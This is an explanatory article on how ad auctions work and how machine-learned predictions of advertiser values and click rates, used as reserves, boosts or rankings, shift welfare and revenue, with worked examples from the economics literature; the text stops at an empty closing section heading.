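# How machine-learned predictions of bidder values change welfare and revenue in online ad auctions

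## How ad auctions work, and what they achieve without predicting each advertiser's value

In online ad auctions, search engines, social networks, websites and apps automatically sell advertising space to competing advertisers. A new auction runs every time somebody types a search or opens a page with room for an ad, so a winning advertiser buys one chance to reach one person. Google's revenue in 2005 was $6.14 billion, and *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) attributes more than 98 percent of it to auctions.

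Sellers usually hold auctions because they do not know what buyers would pay. Ad platforms know more than most sellers because they keep records of past bids, clicks and purchases. A machine-learning model trained on these records can estimate an advertiser's value for a particular ad opportunity, meaning the most that advertiser would pay for it. A platform can use this estimate, called a value prediction, to change who wins or what the winner pays.

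Economists judge a change to an ad auction by its effect on welfare and revenue. Welfare is the total value that winning advertisers get from their ad space, before subtracting what they pay. Revenue is the total the seller collects. Welfare minus revenue is the advertisers' surplus. The natural baseline for testing whether predictions raise any of these is an auction whose designer knows how values vary across advertisers but has no estimate of any individual advertiser's value.

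### From a search to a charge

*The ad auction*, a Google help page for advertisers, uses the example of a search for "pizza delivery". Google's system gathers the ads whose keywords match the search closely enough and discards ineligible ones, such as ads that target another country. It then removes ads below a minimum Ad Rank (Google's name for an ad's overall score) and shows the rest in order of that score. The process repeats with every search, and the same ads may appear in a different order.

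The advertiser's part of the score is its bid, which Google defines as the most the advertiser is willing to pay for a click. The rest now depends on many factors related to the ad, the person looking at it and the competition. According to Edelman and colleagues, Google at first simply multiplied each bid by the ad's estimated click-through rate, the probability that a user who sees the ad will click on it.

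Suppose advertiser A bids $2 per click and the platform expects 5 percent of users to click on its ad. A's bid is then worth an expected 10 cents each time the ad is shown. Advertiser B bids $3, but the platform expects only 3 percent of users to click, so B's bid is worth 9 cents. A wins despite bidding less. A pays only if the user clicks, and the price is $1.80, the lowest bid that would still have matched B's 9 cents.

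A minimum score can also set the price. Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)* gives an example of five ads with Ad Ranks of 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5. An ad needs at least 40 to appear above the search results and at least 8 to appear below them. Above the results, the advertiser with 80 pays just enough to beat the one with 50, who pays just enough to reach 40 because no lower-ranked ad is eligible there. Below the results, the advertiser with 30 pays enough to beat the one with 10, who pays enough to reach 8. The ad with 5 does not appear. These thresholds work as reserve prices, the lowest prices the seller will accept.

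Google sets new *Ad Rank thresholds* at each auction, using factors that include the ad's quality and position, the user's location and device, and the topic of the search. Google does not list an estimate of what the individual advertiser would pay among these factors, though it says they help give the right consideration to "the value advertisers place on users' engagement with their ads".

Google's prices also depart from the simple rule because an advertiser may pay more per click as its ad's score lead over another ad widens, in return for being more likely to win. Competitors further down the page can therefore affect the price too.

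### Pricing rules

Advertiser A pays according to the second-price rule, under which the winner pays the least that would still have won. With one slot and equal click probabilities, that is the second-highest bid. Economists also call this a Vickrey auction, after William Vickrey. It is truthful, meaning that an advertiser who wants to maximise value minus payment can do no better than bid its true value. The advertiser's bid determines only whether it wins, and its rivals' bids determine the price. Suppose a click is worth $5 to the advertiser. Bidding $4 instead of $5 changes the outcome only when the best rival bid is between $4 and $5, and then the advertiser misses a click it could have bought at a profit. Bidding $6 instead changes the outcome only when the best rival bid is between $5 and $6, and then the advertiser pays more than the click is worth.

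A search page has several slots, and the second-price rule extends to them in two ways. Under the generalised second-price auction (GSP), which the search engines adopted, each advertiser pays per click the bid of the advertiser one place below. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule (VCG), each advertiser pays for the harm it does to the others, which is the value they would have obtained without it minus the value they obtain with it.

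Edelman and colleagues compare GSP and VCG in an example with two slots, which bring 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and three advertisers, who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. If all three bid truthfully, GSP charges the top advertiser $4 for each of 200 clicks, or $800, and the next one $2 for each of 100 clicks, or $200. VCG also charges the advertiser in the lower slot $200, but the top advertiser pays $600. Of that, $200 is for pushing the third advertiser off the page and $400 is for taking 100 clicks from the second advertiser. Welfare is $2,400 an hour under both auctions, but revenue is $1,000 under GSP and $800 under VCG.

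That comparison overstates GSP's advantage because it holds the bids fixed, and GSP is not truthful in general. Suppose the lower slot brings 199 clicks instead of 100. If the top advertiser bids its true value of $10, it gains $6 on each of 200 clicks, or $1,200. If it bids $3, it drops to the lower slot, pays $2 a click and gains $8 on each of 199 clicks, or $1,592. Bidding below one's true value to pay less is called bid shading. Much of GSP's apparent advantage can disappear once advertisers adjust their bids. Edelman and colleagues model this adjustment as an auction with a rising price. They find a single equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no advertiser gains by departing alone), in which every advertiser gains the same amount as under VCG. Theorists therefore often analyse a truthful auction and expect the results to carry over to GSP.

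In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so every advertiser has a reason to bid less than a click is worth to it. Overture began selling search ads this way in 1997, and the bids did not settle. In the three-advertiser example, the $4 advertiser bids $2.01 to be sure of a slot, the $10 advertiser bids $2.02 to stay above it, the $4 advertiser answers with $2.03, and so on. Google launched a pay-per-click auction with GSP pricing in February 2002, and Overture then adopted GSP pricing too.

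Display advertising, the banners and videos on other firms' sites and apps, later moved the opposite way, to first-price auctions. The change described in Google's *Simplifying programmatic* applied to display and video space sold through Google Ad Manager, but not to Google Search or YouTube. According to Google (2019), all traffic on its ad exchange used first-price rules by December 2019. Google completed the same switch for AdSense on 17 November 2021. Buyers in these auctions can use algorithms to shade their bids and avoid overpaying, as AdExchanger noted at the time in *Google Switches To First-Price Auction*.

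### Two kinds of prediction and three uses

The click probability used in the ranking is a prediction about users, and what the advertiser would pay for the click is a separate unknown. In *Refine Predictions Ad Infinitum?*, Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen (2018) treat estimating click probabilities as a machine-learning problem, which the search engine solves using features of the ad and the query. The value of a click depends on how often a visitor goes on to buy and on the profit from each sale. The search engine sees neither, so in their model it has to use the auction to get the advertiser to reveal that value. An advertiser's value for one showing of its ad is its value per click multiplied by the click probability.

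A platform can constantly check its click predictions against actual clicks. It can't check a prediction of an advertiser's value this way, because it never observes the value, only a bid that may or may not equal it. The distinction is somewhat less clear when an advertiser uses an autobidder, software that turns a goal such as "as many sales as possible at this average cost" into individual bids. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) explains that the values in such a system may themselves contain predicted click and purchase rates.

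A platform can use a prediction in three ways. It can use it to rank ads, as search engines do with click probabilities. It can use it to set a reserve price, which is called personalised if it differs by advertiser. Or it can use it to give an advertiser a boost, an amount that the platform adds to the bid when ranking ads and subtracts when setting the price. If A bids 50 cents with a boost of 20 cents and B bids 60 cents with no boost, A wins with a score of 70 and pays 40 cents, the bid at which A would have tied with B. A second-price auction with reserves or boosts stays truthful as long as an advertiser's own bid does not affect them.

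### What the plain auction achieves

An ad auction can maximise welfare without predicting advertisers' values, provided advertisers care about value minus payment and the estimated click probabilities are accurate. In a one-slot second-price auction, these advertisers bid their true values and the one with the highest value wins, so even a platform that knew every advertiser's value could not achieve higher welfare.

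Suppose two advertisers compete for one slot, and their values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The higher value averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3. On average, welfare is therefore 2/3 and revenue is 1/3, which leaves the two advertisers a combined surplus of 1/3.

A first-price auction gives the same figures. If the rival bids half its value, a bid of b wins with probability 2b (for b up to 1/2), and an advertiser with value v maximises 2b(v − b) by bidding v/2. So both bid half their values, the higher value still wins, and average revenue is half the average higher value of 2/3, or 1/3. Myerson (1981) proved in *Optimal Auction Design* that expected revenue depends only on who receives the item in each case and on what a bidder with the lowest possible value can expect to gain, so two auctions that match on both raise the same revenue on average, whatever their payment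 rules.

A seller who wants more revenue therefore has to change who gets the slot, for example by threatening to leave it empty.

### The best reserve from the distribution alone

Myerson worked out how far the seller should take that threat when it knows only the distribution of each bidder's value. Write F(v) for the probability that a value is v or less, and f(v) for the density at v. The virtual value is

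φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v).

The subtracted term reflects the revenue the seller loses because it can't see advertisers' values. If an advertiser with value v can win, any advertiser with a higher value could pretend its value is v and pay less, so the seller has to let it keep some of the difference. Expected revenue in any truthful auction equals the expected virtual value of the winner, minus any surplus left to bidders with the lowest possible value. The seller's best plan is therefore to sell to the advertiser with the highest virtual value, and to keep the slot when every virtual value is below what the slot is worth to the seller. The simple version of this plan requires virtual values to rise with true values, a condition economists call regularity.

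For values uniform between 0 and 1, F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, so the virtual value is 2v − 1, which is zero at v = 1/2. If an empty slot is worth nothing to the platform, the optimal auction is a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2, regardless of how many such advertisers take part.

With two advertisers there are three cases:

- Both values fall below 1/2, with probability 1/4. The slot stays empty. The higher value in these cases averages 1/3, so welfare drops by 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12.
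- One value lies above 1/2 and one below, with probability 1/2. The winner pays the reserve of 1/2, where it would have paid 1/4 on average.
- Both values lie above 1/2, with probability 1/4. The reserve has no effect, and the winner pays the lower value, 2/3 on average.

Revenue rises from 4/12 to 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12, while welfare falls from 8/12 to 7/12. The advertisers' surplus halves, from 1/3 to 1/6, so they lose twice what the platform gains. The difference is the value of the slots that go unsold.

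The designer needs the right distribution of advertisers' values here, but no estimate for any individual advertiser. If the seller has the distribution wrong, Myerson's auction remains truthful but loses revenue, a risk Myerson notes with the usual "garbage-in, garbage-out" warning. Estimating the distribution from past bids is a separate practical problem for platforms.

Knowledge about groups of advertisers is enough to set personalised reserves. Suppose advertiser A's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and B's is uniform between 0 and 2. Their virtual values are 2v − 1 and 2v − 2, so A faces a reserve of 1/2 and B a reserve of 1. If A's value is 0.8 and B's is 1.2, their virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4. A wins although B values the slot more, so the optimal auction loses welfare even though the slot sells. This handicap discourages B from bidding as if its value were low.

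### One more bidder

Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, compared the value of better auction design with the value of finding another buyer. They showed that an auction with N + 1 bidders and no reserve price earns more on average than the best possible selling procedure with N bidders.

In the running example, adding a third advertiser raises welfare to 3/4, the average of the highest of three values, and revenue to 1/2, the average of the second highest. Keeping two advertisers and setting the optimal reserve yields revenue of only 5/12 and lowers welfare. Either change cuts each original advertiser's expected surplus from 1/6 to 1/12.

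Bulow and Klemperer's proof treats a bidder's virtual value as marginal revenue, in the monopolist's sense. With N bidders and the optimal reserve, expected revenue is the average of the largest among N marginal revenues and zero. With N + 1 bidders and no reserve, the extra bidder's marginal revenue replaces the zero. That marginal revenue averages zero when the lowest possible value is zero. Sometimes it is above zero and the extra bidder wins, and when it is below zero the seller can often sell to another bidder instead, so the replacement raises revenue on average.

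The argument requires that marginal revenue rise with value (regularity), that all bidders' values follow the same distribution, and that every bidder be "serious", with a value at least as high as the seller's own. The last condition matters a good deal. In Bulow and Klemperer's example with one existing bidder, adding a second raises at least as much revenue as setting a reserve only if the second is serious with probability at least 3/4. With two existing bidders, a serious third adds 1/6 to revenue and the reserve adds 1/12, so the third needs to be serious only half the time.

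Bulow and Klemperer's result is also affected by whether bidders' values are independent. When values are correlated, a seller who can use any scheme, including charging losing bidders, can generally extract the bidders' entire surplus, and adding a bidder cannot raise as much revenue. The result still holds under one common form of correlation, in which a high value for one bidder makes high values for the others more likely, if the seller uses standard procedures in which losers do not pay.

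They concluded that a seller will often do better by working to expand the market than by calculating the ideal mechanism. Their main case was the sale of a company, where the seller can look for another buyer. An ad platform has less control over how many advertisers want to reach one person at one moment. It can also combine an extra bidder with a reserve. With three advertisers, a reserve of 1/2 adds 1/32 to revenue, bringing it to 17/32, whereas it added 1/12 with two advertisers.

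### A reserve for each advertiser

Now give the platform a value prediction for each of the two advertisers, and let it set each one's reserve at γ times that advertiser's true value, with γ somewhere between 0 and 1. The platform fixes the reserves before the bids arrive, so an advertiser cannot lower its reserve by bidding less in this auction, and truthful bidding is still best. (That changes if today's bids train tomorrow's predictions.)

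Both advertisers bid their values and clear their reserves, so the one with the higher value always wins and welfare stays at 2/3. The winner pays the larger of its rival's value and its own reserve. If the winner's value is m, the rival's value is uniform between 0 and m, so it equals um, where u is uniform between 0 and 1. The winner's reserve is γm, so the price is m times the larger of u and γ.

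With probability γ, u falls below γ and the larger of the two is γ. With probability 1 − γ, u lies above γ and averages (1 + γ)/2. The average is

γ × γ + (1 − γ) × (1 + γ)/2 = (1 + γ²)/2.

Since m averages 2/3, revenue is 2/3 × (1 + γ²)/2 = (1 + γ²)/3. The advertisers' surplus is the rest of the 2/3, which is (1 − γ²)/3. Compared with the plain auction, the prediction creates no value here and moves γ²/3 from the advertisers to the platform.

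| Design | Welfare | Revenue | Advertisers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two advertisers, no reserve | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two advertisers, reserve 1/2 | 7/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 |
| Three advertisers, no reserve | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two advertisers, reserves at half of each value | 2/3 | 5/12 | 1/4 |
| Two advertisers, reserves at 90% of each value | 2/3 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

Crude predictions add little revenue, with reserves at a tenth of each advertiser's value raising it by 1 percent. Reserves at half of each value bring in exactly as much as Myerson's optimal reserve and, unlike his, never leave a slot empty. At about 71 percent of each value, reserves raise as much revenue as adding a third advertiser would, and higher percentages raise more. Myerson's reserve is the best a seller can do knowing only the distribution of values, so these results don't contradict his.

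Boosts based on the same predictions would reduce the platform's revenue in this example. If the platform adds β times each advertiser's value to its bid, the ranking doesn't change and welfare stays at 2/3. But the winner pays less, because its boost is subtracted from its price and is larger than the runner-up's. Revenue falls to 1/(3(1 + β)), so a boost equal to the full value cuts it in half, to 1/6. Any argument for boosts has to rely on settings where bids differ from values, as with autobidders.

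The risk with reserves is different, because one set too high can lose the sale. A higher reserve earns the platform more as long as it stays below the advertiser's value, but a reserve just above that value disqualifies the advertiser's truthful bid. The platform collects 0.66 on average when both reserves are at 99 percent of value, but at 101 percent it sells nothing, so welfare and revenue are both zero. If only the higher-value advertiser's reserve is too high, the slot goes to the other advertiser. With values of 0.8 and 0.5, overestimating the first by one cent can reduce welfare by 0.3.

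*Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World* (2021) lists the requirement that reserves not exceed values as a limitation of its results. It notes that a designer can meet this requirement by scaling reserves down, but only with some knowledge of how far the predictions may overshoot. If they are never more than 10 percent off in either direction, dividing each by 1.1 keeps every reserve between 82 and 100 percent of the true value, which guarantees revenue of about 0.56. Rare large errors are harder to guard against. Suppose one prediction in a hundred is twice the true value and the rest are exact. Halving every reserve would prevent the lost sales, but revenue would fall from nearly 2/3 to little more than 5/12. Leaving the reserves unchanged would cost the platform about half a percent.

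## More precise click predictions: higher welfare, sometimes lower revenue

Search engines rank ads by bid times predicted click rate, so a better click prediction can change who wins and what the winner pays. Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen describe two pizzerias, one in San Francisco and one in San Jose, competing for a single slot next to the results for "pizza". Half the users are in each city. A user always clicks on the local pizzeria's ad and clicks on the other ad half the time. If the search engine's location data shows only that the user is in the Bay Area, the predicted click rate is 0.75 for both ads.

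Suppose a click is worth $1 to each pizzeria and both bid $1. Without data on the searcher's city, the two ads tie with a score of 75 cents. The winner pays $1 per click and gets 0.75 clicks per search on average, so welfare and revenue are both 75 cents per search. With that data, the local ad scores $1 and the distant one 50 cents. The local pizzeria wins, gets a click on every search and pays 50 cents for each, so welfare rises to $1 per search and revenue falls to 50 cents.

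The pizzerias gain the whole difference, an average of 25 cents each per search. Half of their gain is new value, because users now see the ad they are more likely to click. The other half comes out of the platform's revenue.

### Refining a prediction

A click model sorts searches and ads into groups and predicts one click rate for each group. Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen call a second model a refinement of the first if it splits the groups further and the new rates average out to the old one, as 1 and 0.5 average out to 0.75. Both models are then calibrated, meaning that ads with a predicted rate of 0.75 get clicks 75 percent of the time. Badanidiyuru (2026), in *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions*, stresses that refinement adds detail to predictions that were already right on average, rather than correcting wrong ones.

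With two advertisers and fixed bids, welfare is the average of the higher score and revenue is the average of the lower one. Splitting a group can't reduce welfare, since the platform could go on showing the same ad to everyone in the group. Splitting also leaves each ad's average score unchanged, so welfare and revenue add up to the same total as before. Any increase in welfare therefore reduces revenue by the same amount, and the advertisers gain twice that amount.

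More precise predictions can raise welfare and lower revenue even when the bidders aren't evenly matched. In an example of Badanidiyuru's, a sale is worth $10 to one advertiser and $8 to the other, and there are two equally large groups of users. The first advertiser's ad leads to a sale with probability 0.2 in the first group and 0.6 in the second. For the second advertiser's ad, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. If the platform can't tell the groups apart, the first advertiser always wins, and each showing yields an average of $4 in welfare and $2.40 in revenue. If it can, each advertiser wins the group where its ad is more likely to lead to a sale, so welfare rises to $5 and revenue falls to $1.40.

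### Thin competition, and how more bidders reverse the loss

Knowing the user's city costs the platform money because it leaves only one strong bidder for each user. Suppose a second pizzeria opens in San Francisco. Two local ads now compete for each San Francisco user and push the price up to $1, while San Jose users still bring in 50 cents. Average revenue is 75 cents, the same as when the platform doesn't know the city. If San Jose also gets a second pizzeria, revenue is $1 for every search and the platform collects the entire gain in welfare.

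In *When Does Improved Targeting Increase Revenue?*, Hummel and McAfee (2015) found a similar pattern in a more general model, where advertisers either bid their average value for every user or learn their exact value for each user before bidding. Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen show that refining a click prediction is mathematically equivalent to giving advertisers such information.

If advertisers' values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, then without targeting each advertiser bids the average value, 1/2, so revenue is 1/2. With targeting, revenue is the second-highest value, which averages 1/3 with two advertisers, 1/2 with three and 3/5 with four. Hummel and McAfee prove that for other distributions, too, targeting always lowers revenue with two advertisers. With three, it raises revenue if high values are more common than low ones and lowers it if they are less common.

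With four or more bidders, targeting raises revenue if the values have a monotone hazard rate, which means that (1 − F(v))/f(v), in the notation used for virtual values, never rises with v. This rules out fat tails, where a few very large values pull up the average. Advertisers bid that average when they can't target, but when they can, the price is the second-highest value, which is seldom very large. For any number of bidders, some distribution has tails fat enough for targeting to reduce revenue.

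These results hardly change if the seller can set a reserve price. When some bidders are stronger than others, targeting still raises revenue if the most frequent winner wins less than 30.4 percent of the time, and may lower it otherwise. Revenue falls if only the strongest bidder can target, but rises if only a weak bidder can, because that bidder can then compete hard for the users who suit it.

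Hummel and McAfee consider it unlikely that perfect targeting would leave a single relevant advertiser for each user, as some people in the industry feared it would. They reason that most advertising tries to influence choices that customers have not yet made. Coca-Cola, for instance, advertises heavily to people who already know its products.

### When the platform also cares about revenue

The pizzerias' auction maximises welfare, so nothing protects its revenue. A platform that knew a click was worth $1 could set a reserve of $1 per click, and would then collect 75 cents per search without the city and $1 with it. Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen generalise this to platforms that know only the distribution of values and maximise a fixed mix, (1 − α) × welfare + α × revenue, with α between 0 and 1. The best auction for that mix multiplies each ad's click rate by

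v − α(1 − F(v))/f(v)

and shows the ad with the highest score, unless all scores are negative. With α = 0 this is the welfare-maximising auction, and with α = 1 it is Myerson's revenue-maximising one.

The first theorem is that refining the predictions never lowers the chosen mix of welfare and revenue on average. The platform could always ignore the extra detail, so it can't do worse by making the best use of it. But either part of the mix may fall while the other rises. Under the revenue-maximising auction, welfare can fall while revenue rises.

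Their second theorem gives conditions under which welfare rises too, whatever the mix. Advertisers' values per click must follow the same distribution, with a monotone hazard rate, and the refinement must be "flip-spread", meaning that it moves the ratio of two ads' predicted click rates further from 1 or to the other side of 1. The pizzerias' refinement qualifies because their ratio starts at 1 and becomes 2 or 1/2. So does any refinement of a model that predicts the same click rate for all the competing ads.

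Suppose the pizzerias' values per click are uniformly distributed between 0 and $1. A San Jose user searches when a click is worth 90 cents to the San Francisco pizzeria and 75 cents to the San Jose one, so their virtual values are 80 and 50 cents. If click predictions ignore the user's city, the revenue-maximising auction shows the San Francisco ad, which creates 45 cents of expected value because this user clicks on it half the time. If the predictions use the city, the scores are 40 and 50 cents, so the San Jose ad wins and creates 75 cents of expected value.

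If a click were worth only 60 cents to the San Jose pizzeria, its score would be 20 cents and the San Francisco ad would win despite being worth less. But the San Francisco ad would also have won if the prediction had not used the city, so the refinement did no harm. Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen prove that, under their conditions, whenever the auction ranks a less valuable ad above a more valuable one after refinement, it also did so before.

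### A refinement that lowers welfare

In the counterexample, a national chain competes with an artisan pizzeria in San Francisco. The chain's click rate is 0.8 everywhere. The artisan's is 0.4 in San Francisco, where just under a quarter of the users are, and almost zero elsewhere, for an average of 0.1. Each advertiser's value per click, v, is drawn uniformly from between $3 and $5, so its virtual value is 2v − 5. The chain's ad is always worth more, at least $2.40 per showing compared with at most $2 for the artisan's.

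If the user's location is unknown, the revenue-maximising auction always shows the chain's ad, because the chain's score is at least 80 cents and the artisan's is at most 50 cents. Knowing that the user is in San Francisco raises the artisan's score to between 40 cents and $2, so the artisan can sometimes win. For example, if a click is worth $3.20 to the chain and $4.50 to the artisan, their scores are $1.12 and $1.60. The artisan wins even though its ad is worth $1.80 and the chain's is worth $2.56.

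Across all possible values, the artisan wins about 14 percent of San Francisco searches. Average welfare in those searches falls from $3.20 to about $3.09, while revenue rises from $2.40 to about $2.46. Together, the advertisers are about 17 cents worse off per search. The platform earns more because the chance of losing to the artisan makes the chain pay more when its value is high.

This refinement isn't flip-spread, because the ratio of click rates falls from 8 to 2, which is closer to 1. Welfare seems to fall only when the predicted click rates start far apart. Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen calculate that if the artisan's predicted rate had already been above 0.4, raising it towards 0.8 would have increased welfare.

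Fat-tailed values can also make average welfare fall when the auction uses the city, even with the original two pizzerias. Suppose values range from $2 to $1,001 but are mostly near the bottom, and virtual values barely rise with value at first. If a click is worth $10 to the distant pizzeria and $4 to the local one, their virtual values are $1.08 and $1.01. The distant pizzeria wins if the auction ignores the city. Once the auction uses the city, the local pizzeria nearly always wins, even when showing its ad is worth $4 and showing the distant one's is worth $5.

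### Refinement with autobidders

Autobidders weaken these guarantees further, though not in every auction. Badanidiyuru studies autobidders with a target for the average cost per sale, and assumes that the target equals the advertiser's value for a sale. In a first-price auction without budgets, these autobidders bid the target times the predicted probability of a sale. The winner pays its full value, so revenue equals welfare and neither can fall when predictions are refined.

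In a second-price auction, more precise predictions can lower both welfare and revenue. Badanidiyuru's example has four searches and two advertisers, A with a target of $10 per sale and B with a target of $1. With coarse predictions, A wins the first two searches and B the last two, and welfare and revenue are each $3.23. With exact predictions, B also wins the second search, although A's ad is worth 50 cents there and B's is worth 30. B pays about 74 cents for it, far above its target rate, and offsets this with very cheap sales in the last search. Welfare and revenue both drop to $3.03.

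The first-price guarantee also fails when advertisers have budgets. In another of his examples, a finer model lets an advertiser with a limited budget win three searches instead of two for the same total spending. The advertiser displaces a rival that would have paid more, so revenue falls by 16.8 percent. Welfare falls by the same percentage if each advertiser's value counts only up to its budget, a common measure when advertisers have budgets.

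| Bidders | Auction | Can refinement lower revenue? | Can it lower welfare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise value minus payment | Second-price | Yes | No |
| Autobidders with a target cost | First-price | No | No |
| Autobidders with a target cost | Second-price | Yes | Yes |
| Autobidders with a target cost and budgets | First-price | Yes | Yes |

These examples show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. Badanidiyuru advises platforms to test how each new model affects auction outcomes before assuming it helps.

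### Making predictions coarser on purpose

If more detailed click predictions lower the platform's revenue, it has a reason to withhold some of the detail. *Calibrated Click-Through Auctions* (Bergemann, Duetting and colleagues, 2021) studies how much a platform can gain by doing so when each predicted click rate must still be right on average. The paper assumes that the platform knows the true click rates and every advertiser's value per click, and that it can't change the auction's rules.

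One of their examples has the same click rates as the pizzerias. Using only the average of 0.75 for both ads yields revenue of 75 cents, against 50 cents with exact rates. A third option does better than either. The platform assigns each ad a predicted rate of 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9375, partly at random:

- In four searches out of five, the local ad gets the next rate above its rival's (0.75 against 0.6, or 0.9375 against 0.75). It wins, gets a click and pays 80 cents, because the rival's rate is 80 percent of its own.
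- In one search out of five, both ads get 0.6 or both get 0.9375. A random one wins, pays $1 per click and gets 0.75 clicks on average.

Revenue is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 75 = 79 cents. Each rate alone is still correct on average. For example, an ad with a rate of 0.75 is local half the time, but if its rival has a rate of 0.6, it is always local and its true click rate is 1. The platform uses both rates to pick the right winner, and the small gap between them keeps the price high.

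With more rates, spaced more closely, ties become rare and the price approaches $1. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, for any number of symmetric bidders, the platform can bring revenue as close as it likes to the highest possible welfare.

| Click rates used for the two pizzerias | Welfare | Revenue | Pizzerias' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0 |
| Exact | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
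| Three blurred rates | $0.95 | $0.79 | $0.16 |
| Many blurred rates, in the limit | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0 |

Less precise click predictions can also raise revenue when bidders are unequal. Suppose a click is worth $1 to both a chain and a small rival. In half of all searches, the chain's click rate is 100% and the rival's is 40%. In the other half, the rates are 60% and 20%. The auction earns an average of 30 cents per search whether it uses exact rates for both advertisers or average rates for both. If it uses the chain's average rate of 80% and the rival's exact rates, it earns 32.5 cents, because the chain then pays more per click in the searches where it gets more clicks.

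Advertisers can't avoid this effect by bidding differently. *Bayesian Calibrated Click-Through Auction* (2023) notes that the information in these auctions affects only the allocation and the payments, not the bids. *Optimal Calibrated Signaling in Digital Auctions* (2025) examines a case where information does affect bids. The platform sends each autobidder a calibrated estimate, the autobidder bids that amount, and the platform chooses the estimates to maximise the expected second-highest bid.

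This result depends heavily on the assumption that the platform knows every advertiser's value per click. A platform with that knowledge could earn the same revenue using exact click rates instead of blurred ones, by setting each advertiser's reserve at that advertiser's value. Bergemann and colleagues leave open which scheme is best when advertisers' values are private.

### Training a click model for the auction

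The most accurate click model does not always produce the highest welfare, because prediction errors affect who wins only when they change the ranking. Suppose three ads have bids of $10, $2 and 50 cents and true click rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, so they are worth $1, 80 cents and 45 cents per showing. A model that predicts 0.07 for the first ad and is exact on the others ranks the second ad first, which lowers welfare by 20 cents per showing. A model that predicts 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 makes much larger errors but still ranks the first ad highest.

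Platforms commonly train click models with logistic loss, which compares predicted probabilities with actual clicks and ignores bids. Lyu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Ranking Losses of Click-Through Rates Prediction for Welfare Maximization in Ad Auctions*, propose a loss based on pairs of ads. Write b for an ad's bid, f for its predicted click rate and y for the outcome, 1 for a click and 0 for none. For every ordered pair of ads i and j, the loss adds

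bᵢyᵢ − bⱼyⱼ whenever bᵢfᵢ ≤ bⱼfⱼ.

Since y averages to the true click rate, this amount averages to the true difference in value between the two ads. A pair therefore raises the expected loss if the model ranks the more valuable ad lower and reduces it if the model ranks that ad higher. The expected loss is smallest when the model ranks every pair correctly. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the true click rates are among the functions the model can learn, the welfare shortfall is at most half the gap between the model's expected loss and the lowest possible one.

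The loss jumps when two ads swap places, which makes it unsuitable for standard training methods, so the paper replaces the jump with a smooth curve. It also adds ordinary logistic loss because prices depend on the predicted click rates, and a correct ranking could still produce poor revenue. Another version first trains a model in the usual way, then uses its predictions in place of the noisy record of clicks.

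Lyu and colleagues tested this on a public display-ad dataset from the advertising company Criteo. With a standard neural network, welfare was 1.445 under logistic loss, 1.462 with the ranking loss (1.2 percent higher), and 1.466 with the two-model version (1.5 percent higher). The two-model version was slightly worse than the logistic-loss baseline, though, at telling clicked ads from unclicked ones.

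The gains may not carry over to a live platform. The data contain no bids and don't show which ads competed with each other, so the study used artificial bids and treated random batches of ads as auctions. It also didn't measure revenue or let advertisers respond.

Large prediction errors can reduce welfare by much more than that. *A Truthful-in-Expectation 2-Approximation for Pair-Specific Cascade Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports simulations with random errors in the click rates, where a typical estimate was too high or too low by a factor of about 1.6. With these errors, its proposed auction lost about ten percentage points of the highest possible welfare.

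A platform can also lose welfare by using good predictions in the wrong ranking formula. Ranking by bid times click rate is based on the assumption that all ads lose the same share of clicks in a lower slot, but well-known brands may lose less. Suppose a brand's ad is worth $1 in either of two slots, and a rival's is worth 99 cents in the top slot and nothing below. Ranking by top-slot value puts the brand first and yields $1 in total, while the reverse order yields $1.99. *Position Auctions with Externalities and Brand Effects* (Hummel and McAfee, 2014) shows that the usual ranking can lose up to half of the maximum possible welfare.

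### New ads with unknown click rates

A platform learns an ad's click rate by showing it, so it may want to show a new ad even when another looks slightly better. This lowers welfare now but may raise it in later auctions. Hummel and McAfee (2016), in *Machine Learning in an Auction Environment*, work out how large a bonus the platform should add to a new ad's score to maximise welfare over time.

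Suppose the new ad is worth an expected 5 cents per showing, and the best competing score is uniform between 0 and 10 cents. A 1-cent bonus changes the winner in a tenth of auctions and wastes an average of half a cent in each of those. It therefore costs an average of 0.05 cents per auction, and doubling the bonus quadruples that cost.

The benefit is small because uncertainty about an ad's click rate lowers welfare only slightly once the ad has been shown a few hundred times. A score that is off by 1 cent in either direction also lowers welfare by 0.05 cents per auction, or 0.8 percent in this example. An ad with a $1 bid and a 5 percent click rate reaches that precision after about 475 showings, and one more showing then adds only about 0.0001 cents of welfare in each later auction.

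In general, after k showings the typical error of the estimate is proportional to 1/√k. The probability of picking the wrong ad and the loss from picking it are also proportional to 1/√k, so the expected loss is proportional to 1/k. One more showing reduces that expected loss by an amount proportional to 1/k². The best bonus shrinks at the same rate, and Hummel and McAfee express it as proportional to the variance of the estimate divided by the number of showings. Standard learning algorithms use a bonus proportional to the standard deviation, which shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to 1/√k.

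The difference arises because those algorithms are designed for alternatives that stay the same from round to round. In ad auctions the competition varies, so a new ad sometimes wins without a bonus because its rivals are weak, and the platform learns about the ad from these showings. For realistic amounts of uncertainty, Hummel and McAfee found that adding the best possible bonus raises welfare by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

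## Reserve prices estimated from bids: field experiments at Yahoo and other publishers

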